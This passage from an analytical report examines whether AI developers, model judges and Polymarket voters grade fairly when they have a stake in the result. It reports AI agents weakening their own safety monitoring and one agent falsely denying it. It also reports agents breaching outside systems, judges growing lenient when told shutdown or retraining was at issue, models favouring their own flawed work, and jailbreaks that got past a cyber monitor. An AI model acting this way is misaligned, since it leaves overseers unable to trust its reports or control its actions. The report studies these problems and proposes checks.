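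Karnofsky's account is rare evidence from an insider that a stake in the result put pressure on the grader. The account isn't disinterested, because that pressure was also Anthropic's reason for dropping the commitment. Dropping it may even have made the company's grades more honest, because the gain from a false pass (G in the earlier model) is smaller when a verdict no longer forces a pause. But an honest verdict protects the public less if the company doesn't have to act on it.

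Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which looks for broken commitments and has found several. In August 2025 xAI published a framework committing it not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company responded that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just within the limit. One score near a limit may be chance, but if many companies' scores fell just within their limits, it would suggest that they were adjusting models or tests until they passed.

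Google's dispute was over whether an updated model needed new evaluations. Its framework calls for them when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update. It later added that further evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, users had a more capable model for a week before they could read its evaluations.

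In all these disputes, the company read its own rules in a way that let it carry on. But the Midas Project did not pick the disputes at random. A watchdog has little reason to publicise a company's strict reading of an unclear rule, so its complaints would look one-sided even if companies were too strict as often as they were too lenient.

### An outside scorecard

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the nine leading companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

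Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. In risk assessment, which includes outside testing and outside review of a company's own evaluations, no company scored above C+. OpenAI led that area because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with a range of external testers.

The experts were more critical of what happens after the tests. They found that even the fuller safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes the decision. The index recommends that OpenAI's leadership no longer be able to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind set up an independent audit. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they neared a danger threshold.

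The institute campaigns on AI policy as well as grading companies. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. The institute also chose the experts, who include the founder of Encode and other prominent advocates of stricter regulation. These choices make the overall grades less neutral than they look, but they cast little doubt on simple findings, such as the lack of independent audits.

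The index can't show whether companies' verdicts are accurate. Its experts saw what companies had published or told the institute, so a company that described a careless test in detail might outscore one that ran a careful test and kept it private. The evidence also stops on 3 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Benchmarks that depend on the companies they rank

Companies could reduce their discretion by using benchmarks that someone else owns, but the owner may depend on the companies it ranks. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI partly owns. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had reached 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the work. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about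 the funding.

In January 2025, Epoch explained in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch held back. Epoch's staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that the contract had kept them from disclosing the arrangement sooner. They regretted not negotiating harder for openness.

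The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems, which could explain the gap without any leaked answers. Still, OpenAI had chosen to announce a headline figure from a set-up that customers could not buy.

A benchmark maker can check whether access helped by holding back some solutions, since a model trained on the others should do worse on the held-back problems. If it holds nothing back, it has only its sponsor's word. In January 2026, Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the held-back problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, solving 10 of 20, compared with 5 of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI could see. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the result gives no sign that OpenAI exploited its access. Epoch now states OpenAI's ownership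 and access alongside the benchmark.

The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who see two anonymous answers to their question and pick the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before launching Llama 4.

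Picking the highest-scoring version inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. If Meta had submitted 27 identical models, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above the models' true level on average, while a rival with one entry would get no such boost.

The big companies also received more data from Arena, which they could use to train models on the kind of question its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with openly available weights received about 30% between them. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms.

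The site's operators replied that any developer could test privately, that they had published this policy, and that the advantage fades as the released model collects new votes. New votes remove the part of a score that was luck, but not the benefit of tailoring a model to voters' tastes. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, while the downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. The operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their own rules. Several of the critics also had a stake, because they worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

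The site has since become more dependent on the companies it ranks. It began as a university project, but its operators formed a company in 2025 and started selling evaluations to model developers that September. A developer unhappy with its ranking can now take its business elsewhere, though the operators may still rank customers and non-customers in the same way.

### Findings against interest

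Companies also publish much that embarrasses them. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it added two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

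Disclosures like these are stronger evidence of candour when nobody else could have made them. Hugging Face's security team had noticed the break-in itself, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, but outsiders would have struggled to discover what an agent did to OpenAI's internal monitoring. Anthropic also disclosed more than outsiders had forced it to. After the Hugging Face incident, it searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet.

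But people affected by an incident may need to know about it quickly. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A list of 19 cases cannot show how many others a company has missed or left out, or whether it told the victims in time.

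Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that no independent institution would have found these incidents if the companies had kept silent. Both want such an institution to exist. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield helped devise regulatory markets, which Fathom's approach resembles.

OpenAI corrects its safety claims too, sometimes after a release. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, it revised the alignment section to explain that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. It later corrected results from a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong configuration. OpenAI published a log of these changes, which a company intent on hiding its mistakes would not have done, but customers were already using the model when the warning about reliability appeared.

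A developer can be open about unfavourable evidence and still judge itself leniently. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI paid specialists to attack a monitor meant to block dangerous cyber requests. In 1,375 hours they found six universal jailbreaks, methods that got past the monitor on all six sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI published all of this, but decided that the specialists' jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release because it had other layers of defence. That decision may have been correct, but readers couldn't see what results would have stopped the launch.

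### What happened with drug trials

Medical companies have long tested their own products, and researchers can compare their trials with independent ones. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues did so in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They combined the results of 75 papers that compared drug or device studies according to who funded them. Studies funded by manufacturers reported favourable results 27% more often than others, and drew favourable conclusions 34% more often. If 50 in every 100 independent trials favoured the product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored trials would.

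Sponsored trials did not look worse on the usual checks of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. They did slightly better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, so the lean must have other causes. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a good one, and still run the trial impeccably. Companies may also put money into drugs that are more likely to work, which would produce some difference without any bias.

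AI developers have the same opportunities as drug companies to make favourable choices before a test begins, and auditors who check only that the company ran its tests properly would miss those choices. Developers also have more freedom in one respect, because a drug company has to submit its trials to a regulator that decides on approval, whereas an AI developer usually makes the final decision itself. However, repeating an AI test costs far less than repeating a drug trial, provided outsiders have access to the model.

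*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by Turner, Matthews and colleagues, compared published trials of antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive. The FDA had records of 74 trials and had judged only 51% of them positive. Companies had left most of the disappointing trials unpublished or written them up as successes. There is no comparable set of records for AI safety tests, so nobody can calculate what share of all tests, published or not, had favourable results.

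### How to find out

The disputed cases show that companies at least sometimes use their discretion in their own favour. They don't show how often, because outsiders see neither companies' unpublished tests nor a fair sample of their decisions. Outsiders also can't tell bias from honest disagreement using these cases alone. For example, Anthropic's survey made a pass too easy, but METR agreed with the result.

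Blind regrading of a random sample of developers' decisions would provide much better evidence. An outside body would list every decision in which a developer had judged whether a model crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards were good enough. It would draw a random sample from the list and add extra borderline cases, where a developer's stake could most easily affect the verdict. It would then remove the company's name and verdict from each file and give the evidence to graders who gain nothing from either answer.

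The direction of the disagreements would matter more than their number. Suppose graders reviewed 100 of the company's decisions and disagreed with 20. If these were honest differences with no overall lean, the company would be the more lenient party in about ten. If it were more lenient in 16, a split at least that lopsided in its favour would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The graders might be too strict, so some of the files should describe models whose abilities later became clear, to allow both sets of judgments to be checked.

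Regrading the company's file would miss any test the company had left out. Developers could make such omissions visible by registering each planned test with an outside body before running it, as many drug companies now do with trials. Someone would also have to rerun a few tests with a different harness, in case the developer's had understated the model's abilities. Only a handful of companies make these decisions, so collecting a sample of 100 might take years unless it included older models.

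Anthropic has already shown METR private material behind some of its own verdicts, so the access would not be entirely new. But Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews, and METR wants companies to control only the redactions in future reviews. A random sample would be of little use if a company could withdraw its worst cases after seeing the grades.

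## Do models favour their own work when they judge it?

Grading by hand is slow and expensive, so developers leave much of their routine grading to model judges. A model judge has no financial stake in the result, but it often grades its own answers or those of closely related models. If it rates them too highly, it will pass work that should fail, just as a person with a stake might.

### Telling bias from quality

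A model that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. To find out which, researchers need a trusted score, such as an answer key or the marks of careful human graders. A judge overrates an output when it gives that output more than the trusted score. Since a lenient judge may overrate every model's output, *self-preference* is how much more a judge overrates its own output than other models' output.

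Suppose a judge gives its own essays an average of 8.0 out of 10 and a rival's essays 6.5, a raw gap of 1.5 points. Trusted graders give the same essays 7.2 and 6.2, so the judge's essays really were better, by 1 point. The judge overrated its own essays by 0.8 points and the rival's by 0.3, so its self-preference is 0.5 points, a third of the raw gap.

General leniency matters less when a judge has to pick the better of two answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) reports a reading test in which DeepSeek-V3 put its own win rate against other models at 73%. The true rate, based on the answer key, was 66%, so DeepSeek-V3 overrated itself by 7 percentage points, though most of its lead over an even split was deserved. The weaker models in the same test underrated themselves.

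For tasks with no answer key, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two other models score 2,000 answers. They used only pairs whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. If a judge keeps choosing its own answer from such pairs, quality is unlikely to be the reason. To allow for general tastes in style, they also subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that left out the judge's own answers. Across 20 models, the more capable ones were not less biased, and were sometimes more biased.

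This method costs little to run, but it relies on two model judges to decide which answers are equally good. Three human experts grouped some of the answers by quality and agreed with the models about 80% of the time on whether two answers were equal. That is a respectable rate because Yang and colleagues had picked close cases, but an answer key is more reliable.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

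In an influential early study, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries of news articles. The better a model was at identifying its own summaries, the more it preferred them, which suggested that models favour text because they recognise it as their own. But readers can reasonably disagree about which of two summaries is better, so it was hard to tell how much of the preference was justified.

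In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 500 mathematics problems, a large set of factual questions, and short programming tasks, all with checkable answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others. Each judge compared every pair in both orders to cancel out position bias.

Chen and colleagues separated justified from harmful self-preference by looking at questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, preferred its own answer to one of these mathematics problems, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

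Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong when it disagreed with a rival. Suppose the two disagree on 100 problems, and the model is right on 96 of them and chooses its own answer each time. It is wrong on the other four but still chooses its own answer on three. Then 96 of its 99 votes for itself (97%) are justified, yet it has missed three of its four mistakes.

Stronger models generally showed more justified preference for their own answers. On the mathematics and factual questions, they also showed more harmful preference, tending to stick to their answers when those were wrong. A judge's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well it reviews its own work, since a review is only useful when the work contains a mistake.

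### A control for hard questions

A judge that got a question wrong may also pick the wrong answer when judging responses to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies often mistook this weakness for self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues used a control that keeps the question and the better answer fixed but replaces the judge's own bad answer with another model's. If the judge picks its own bad answer 50% of the time and the other model's bad answer 45% of the time, only the extra 5 percentage points count as self-preference. They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery, Chen, and Mahbub and Feng, using 37,448 comparisons in all.

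On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. This share came from verdicts that were wrong, but would have been just as wrong about another model's answer. Only the remaining 10.4% depended on the judge having written the answer. About half of the original findings were still statistically significant after the correction.

The results varied widely between judges:

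| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own wrong or worse answer | Difference from the control, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

A negative number means that the judge was more likely to choose another model's bad answer than its own. GPT-4 was one of these on the news summaries, the kind of task that had first suggested that models favour themselves. (For the summaries, a later model decided which one was better, so these results are less certain than the mathematics ones.)

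The average also hides some strong biases. On mathematics, the control reduced measured self-preference by 99% on average, but several judges raised that figure because their scores turned negative, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its original score, though that result is based on only 20 questions.

The correction also changed which models looked worst. On an instruction-following test, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score before the correction, 49%, and the second lowest after it, 3.2%. On programming, Qwen2.5-72B went from third lowest to highest. A developer that chose its judge by the uncorrected scores could have rejected a fairly neutral model and kept a biased one.

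A judge might look biased only because the mistake in the substitute answer was easier to spot than the mistake in its own. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

### Detailed rubrics

A judge might be less biased when the question is narrower. Under a rubric, the judge decides whether an output meets one stated criterion, such as "no commas", instead of choosing the better of two outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges from five families, each a line of related models from one developer. In one test, the criteria were simple instructions about the form of a reply. In another, the judges predicted whether a program would pass each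 of 5,685 unit tests. Software could determine the correct answers in both tests, so the trusted score was exact.

Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge marked criteria as met when the output had failed them. They divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the output is its own.

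On the programming test, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge could have that ratio and still be right nearly all the time if, for example, it wrongly passed one in ten of its own failures and one in 200 of other models'. Most of the other judges had much lower ratios, such as 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B. On the simpler instructions, almost every judge had a ratio above 1, but only two were clearly so after accounting for chance.

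GPT-5 was a strong programmer, so its failures may have been subtler than other models' and harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups by difficulty, measured by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and compared programs within each group. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and was zero in the easiest, apparently because GPT-5 had no failures there. Difficulty therefore explains some of its high ratio, but far from all of it. For another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much more of that model's ratio.

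The same judges also graded medical conversations against criteria written by people, many of them matters of opinion. The trusted score was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, enough to change its place in a close ranking, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama judges were harder on themselves than on others. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that described a fault, where a judge must declare the fault present to take points off.

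Among the open models that Pombal and colleagues tested both ways, judges favoured their own work significantly less when they used rubrics than when they chose between two outputs, which is the usual alternative. A judge may recognise its own output more easily when it sees a competitor's beside it.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

Researchers have offered several explanations for the remaining preference. A judge may recognise its own text, favour familiar wording, or hold the same false belief that led to the wrong answer.

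There is good evidence that models favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. Mahbub and Feng asked five judges, in a separate prompt, which of two answers they had written. In nearly 6,700 cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right, judges that identified their own answer were much more likely to prefer it (the correlation was 0.63). Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern on the programming test. Open models had a ratio of 1.88 for outputs they identified as their own, and 0.72 for their own outputs that they failed to identify.

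A correlation like this could run the other way, since agreeing with an answer might lead a judge to guess that it wrote it. Mahbub and Feng therefore had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, a change too small for readers to notice. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the drop wasn't mainly due to the edits making the answers worse.

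A judge could also favour its own text because the wording is predictable, without identifying itself as the author. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, meaning that it would have given each next word a high probability. If predictability were the whole explanation, a judge should treat equally predictable text from elsewhere the same way. Pombal and colleagues compared the most predictable quarter of outputs for nine open judges and still found a ratio of 1.48 on the programming test. The ratio was 1.03 on the medical conversations, where these judges had already shown little self-preference. Predictable wording therefore doesn't seem to be enough to explain the bias in programming.

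Mahbub and Feng found that shared beliefs matter when they tried to remove style as a cue by having each judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words. Self-preference increased, as did the judge's recognition of its own answers, whereas self-preference should have almost disappeared if style were the main cue. The judge could still tell the answers apart by what they claimed, and it chose the claim it agreed with.

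In a further test, the researchers swapped the reasoning attached to the judge's wrong answer and the competitor's correct one. The three stronger models became more willing to choose the correct answer when it came with their own reasoning. The source of an argument therefore had some influence on those models, even when the argument supported a conclusion they had not reached.

Models from different families also make some of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model had failed, where the right verdict was always "not met". If the judges' mistakes were independent, the judges would have agreed with one another only as often as chance predicts. The five largest judges agreed more often than that, so they were wrongly passing some of the same failures. Their agreement was 0.31 for the simple instructions and 0.15 for the programming test, on a scale where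 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Roytburg's control can remove these shared mistakes from a measure of self-preference, but it doesn't remove them from the verdicts. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and ten contain a security flaw. Six of the flaws are of a kind the model doesn't know to be dangerous. A reviewer from another family catches eight of the ten, so two flawed programs pass. Another copy of the model misses all six unfamiliar flaws and catches three of the other four, so seven pass. The control would find no self-preference, because the copy would pass the same flaws in anybody's program, but users would still get seven flawed programs instead of two.

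A developer needs to know which problem the judge has, because hiding the author's identity might help with recognition but can't help the judge detect a flaw it doesn't understand.

### Giving the judge a stake

Models can favour their own work without having a stake in the result. In the experiments so far, verdicts had no consequences for the judge or anyone else. *Context Over Content*, described earlier, is the clearest test of stated consequences, and its judges became more lenient when told that retraining or shutdown was at issue. Training can also give a model a real stake. In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that earned reward for a verdict of "wrong" became reluctant to confirm correct solutions.

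The two effects could add up, since a developer's own model may both recognise related work and learn that a bad grade would delay the release. An experiment could separate them by varying the author and the stated consequences independently. Suppose a judge normally passes 30% of other models' wrong answers and 35% of its own. After a warning that failure means retraining, it passes 40% of the others' and 60% of its own. The warning has made it more lenient by 10 points overall, and by another 15 for its own work. If both rates had risen by 10 points, the warning would have made the judge more lenient without making it favour its own work more than before.

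### What reduces the bias

Leaving authors' names off the answers isn't enough, because the judges in these experiments recognised their own work without them. Changing a few words helped, and Mahbub and Feng got a similar improvement on programming tasks by changing the style of the code but not its behaviour. But these edits only address recognition by style. Having the judge rewrite the whole answer made the problem worse, and if an edit changed an answer's claims, the judge would no longer be assessing the same answer.

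Longer reasoning has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before the verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased. When Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 reasoned about the simple instructions, its ratio was 1.7 at the lowest setting, 1.5 at the middle one and 1.6 at the highest. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, asking for separate comparisons on each aspect of quality did better, cutting self-preference by 31.5% on average.

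A judge from another family is a more direct remedy. It has to be another family, because a different model from the same one may be almost as biased. Pombal and colleagues also tested a panel of the largest judge from each of the five families, which decided by majority vote. These are the ratios of false passes on the programming test, compared with outputs from unrelated families:

| Model | Judging its own outputs | Judging outputs from its family | Panel judging the model's outputs |
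|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 0.95 |

The panel greatly reduced GPT-5's advantage but did not eliminate it, perhaps partly because GPT-5 still had a vote. Suppose five judges each wrongly pass 20% of faulty outputs, independently of one another. A majority of them will pass about 6%. If one of the five wrote the output and always votes for it, only two of the other four have to make a mistake, and the panel passes about 18% of that judge's faulty outputs. Replacing that judge with an outsider returns the figure to 6%.

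Replacing the author can't fix mistakes that the other judges share, and Pombal and colleagues think such mistakes explain part of the bias that remained after the vote. It can also be hard to tell which models are related. Developers sometimes train one model on text written by another, so a panel of five brands may be less varied than it appears. The study cites evidence that judges favour models trained on text those judges generated.

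Disagreement within a panel is still useful. When Pombal and colleagues dropped the criteria on which judges often disagreed, self-preference fell. In a safety test, however, the disputed criteria may matter most, so it would be better to have people judge them than to discard them.

People should also check a sample of the cases where the judges agree, because judges that make the same mistake won't disagree. The graders shouldn't know which model wrote an output or what the judge decided. Suppose they regrade 100 of a judge's passes for its own outputs and 100 of its passes for other models' outputs, and overturn 12 of the first group and 4 of the second. The judge seems to be more lenient towards its own outputs by 8 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Regrading 400 from each group would halve that margin.

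Having people regrade the outputs need not be expensive. Yang and colleagues estimated that human annotation for a study with 2,000 answers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At that rate, regrading 800 outputs would cost $2,000 to $3,000, though experts reviewing long or dangerous work would charge much more. Human graders make mistakes too, but they are less likely than a sibling model to make the same mistakes as the model they are grading.

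### Models grading real work

The strongest models in these experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met about two-thirds of the requirements on average in the October 2026 round.

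In November, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and graded their work by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is harmful preference in Chen's sense, and it occurred on the kind of open-ended task for which developers most need a judge.

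The finding alone doesn't show that the models were favouring themselves specifically. They might also have preferred another model's output to the human work, perhaps because models write alike or overlook the same weaknesses. Epoch's staff had some stake in the result too, since they were judging how well a machine could do their own jobs. But whatever the cause, a model that can't tell when a person has done better is a poor choice to decide whether its own research is good enough.

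Anthropic relied on its own models for a more consequential measurement in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI research AI systems carry out. It estimated that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at its figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the work. A separate Claude judge then rated each kind of task on a scale devised by Epoch, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task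 if it does most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. None of the work reached full autonomy, but more than 90% was at least collaborative, the level below "leads".

So Claude did much of the work, gathered the evidence about it and rated its own share. A separate judge keeps the investigator from grading its own report, but both are likely to miss the same things. If the investigator overlooks the hour an engineer spent rescuing a failed experiment, the judge will have no record of it.

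Small errors at the boundary between "collaborative" and "leads" could change the result considerably. Suppose that 90% of the work is either collaborative or led by Claude, and that the judge wrongly labels one in ten collaborative tasks as "leads" but makes no errors in the other direction. The true share that Claude led would then be about 19%, not 26%. The rise since February is harder to explain by this error. If the judge had made the same error then, it would have reported more than 1% unless less than a tenth of the work had been collaborative.

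Nothing suggests that the judge made this error, and it could equally have underrated Claude. Anthropic's interests are also mixed. A high figure advertises Claude's abilities and supports the company's call to slow frontier development, but it also draws attention to a risk that the company's safety rules are meant to limit.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measurements like this one. The evaluators may not find a clear answer to check the measurement against. When METR studied the related question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

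The evaluators could at least learn whether the 26% depends on who does the rating. They could have people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The records are confidential, so it is difficult to send them to another developer's model, but Anthropic could run an open-weight model from a different family on its own computers. Staff and evaluators could then examine the tasks where that model and Claude disagreed, starting with those near the line between collaborating and leading.

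## Does the threat of losing money keep interested voters honest?

Claude loses nothing if it overrates its share of Anthropic's research, but the voters who settle disputed bets on Polymarket lose part of their deposit to UMA if they end up in the minority. Public blockchains record both the votes and the bets, so anyone can look for voters who held a bet on a question they judged. Three news organisations published such searches in May 2026.

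### How often people disagree

Polymarket told the financial magazine Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote over the previous 12 months (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). But UMA held 354 votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 markets were disputed between January and mid-May, already more than in all of 2025.

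Disputes also involve a larger share of the money than of the markets. Bloomberg, which seems to have counted differently, found 230 disputed contracts in April, up from 79 six months earlier. Together they were worth more than $1 billion, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. Polymarket handled $26.2 billion in trades in the first quarter (ReadOn, 2026, *Strange Judges*), or a little under $9 billion a month. Disputed contracts may therefore account for more than a tenth of the money, though the comparison is rough because bets on one contract can build up over many months. A single market on a peace deal with Iran had drawn $345 million by June, when traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

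Most disputes are simpler than that. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. Another 25% ended in "yes", 19% in "no" and 2% in "unknown". Voters can usually spot a premature proposal by checking a date, so a bet can do little to distort their judgement. Statistics about all disputes therefore mostly describe easy ones.

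### What the three investigations counted

Devor randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over a recent four-month period, then used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain records for voters with live bets. In 36 of the 50 markets, people who held bets had voted, and every one of them had voted for the outcome that would pay them.

In a review covering a full year, The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, though a voter with an account may not have bet on the question being judged. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result. ReadOn puts the number of such disputes at more than 300. The Journal also found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes.

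*Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions* (Nicole and Pogkas, Bloomberg) focused on those large holders. Nine wallets accounted for about half of all the UMA tokens used to vote on Polymarket questions over three years. According to the passages quoted in Cross, *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, the nine had almost always voted together and on the winning side.

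Barron's found a conflict of interest in 72% of its markets and the Journal in about 20%, and chance can't explain the gap. If 36 markets in a random sample of 50 have a conflict, the true share is probably between about 58% and 83%. The different periods can't fully explain the gap either, though interested voting may have become more common. At least half of the disputes in the Journal's year came in the first months of 2026. If 72% of those had an interested voter, the share for the whole year would be about 36% even if none of the earlier disputes did.

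The Journal's total probably doesn't include many disputes that ended before a vote, which would have no voters with a conflict of interest. If 300 disputes are a fifth of the total, the total is only about 1,500 for the year, and UMA held 354 votes in one month.

The two publications probably had different tests for what counts as a stake. A person can vote from one wallet and bet from another, so an investigator who traces more links between wallets will find more conflicts. One who ignores small bets will find fewer, and Devor does not mention a minimum size. Both figures probably miss some conflicts, since neither method can catch someone who bets from a wallet that nobody can connect to them.

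Both figures also include markets with only one interested voter, however small that person's vote. If 100 people vote on each market and each voter has a 1% chance of holding a bet on it, about 63% of markets will have at least one voter with a stake. The share of votes cast by interested people would be a more useful figure.

### A vote that matches a bet

Honest voters could also have produced the perfect match between votes and bets in the Barron's sample. Someone who thinks the answer is "no" has reason both to buy "no" shares and to vote "no". Trading also continues while UMA votes, so a bettor who changes their mind after studying the evidence can sell their shares before voting, and the records would then show no live bet against the vote.

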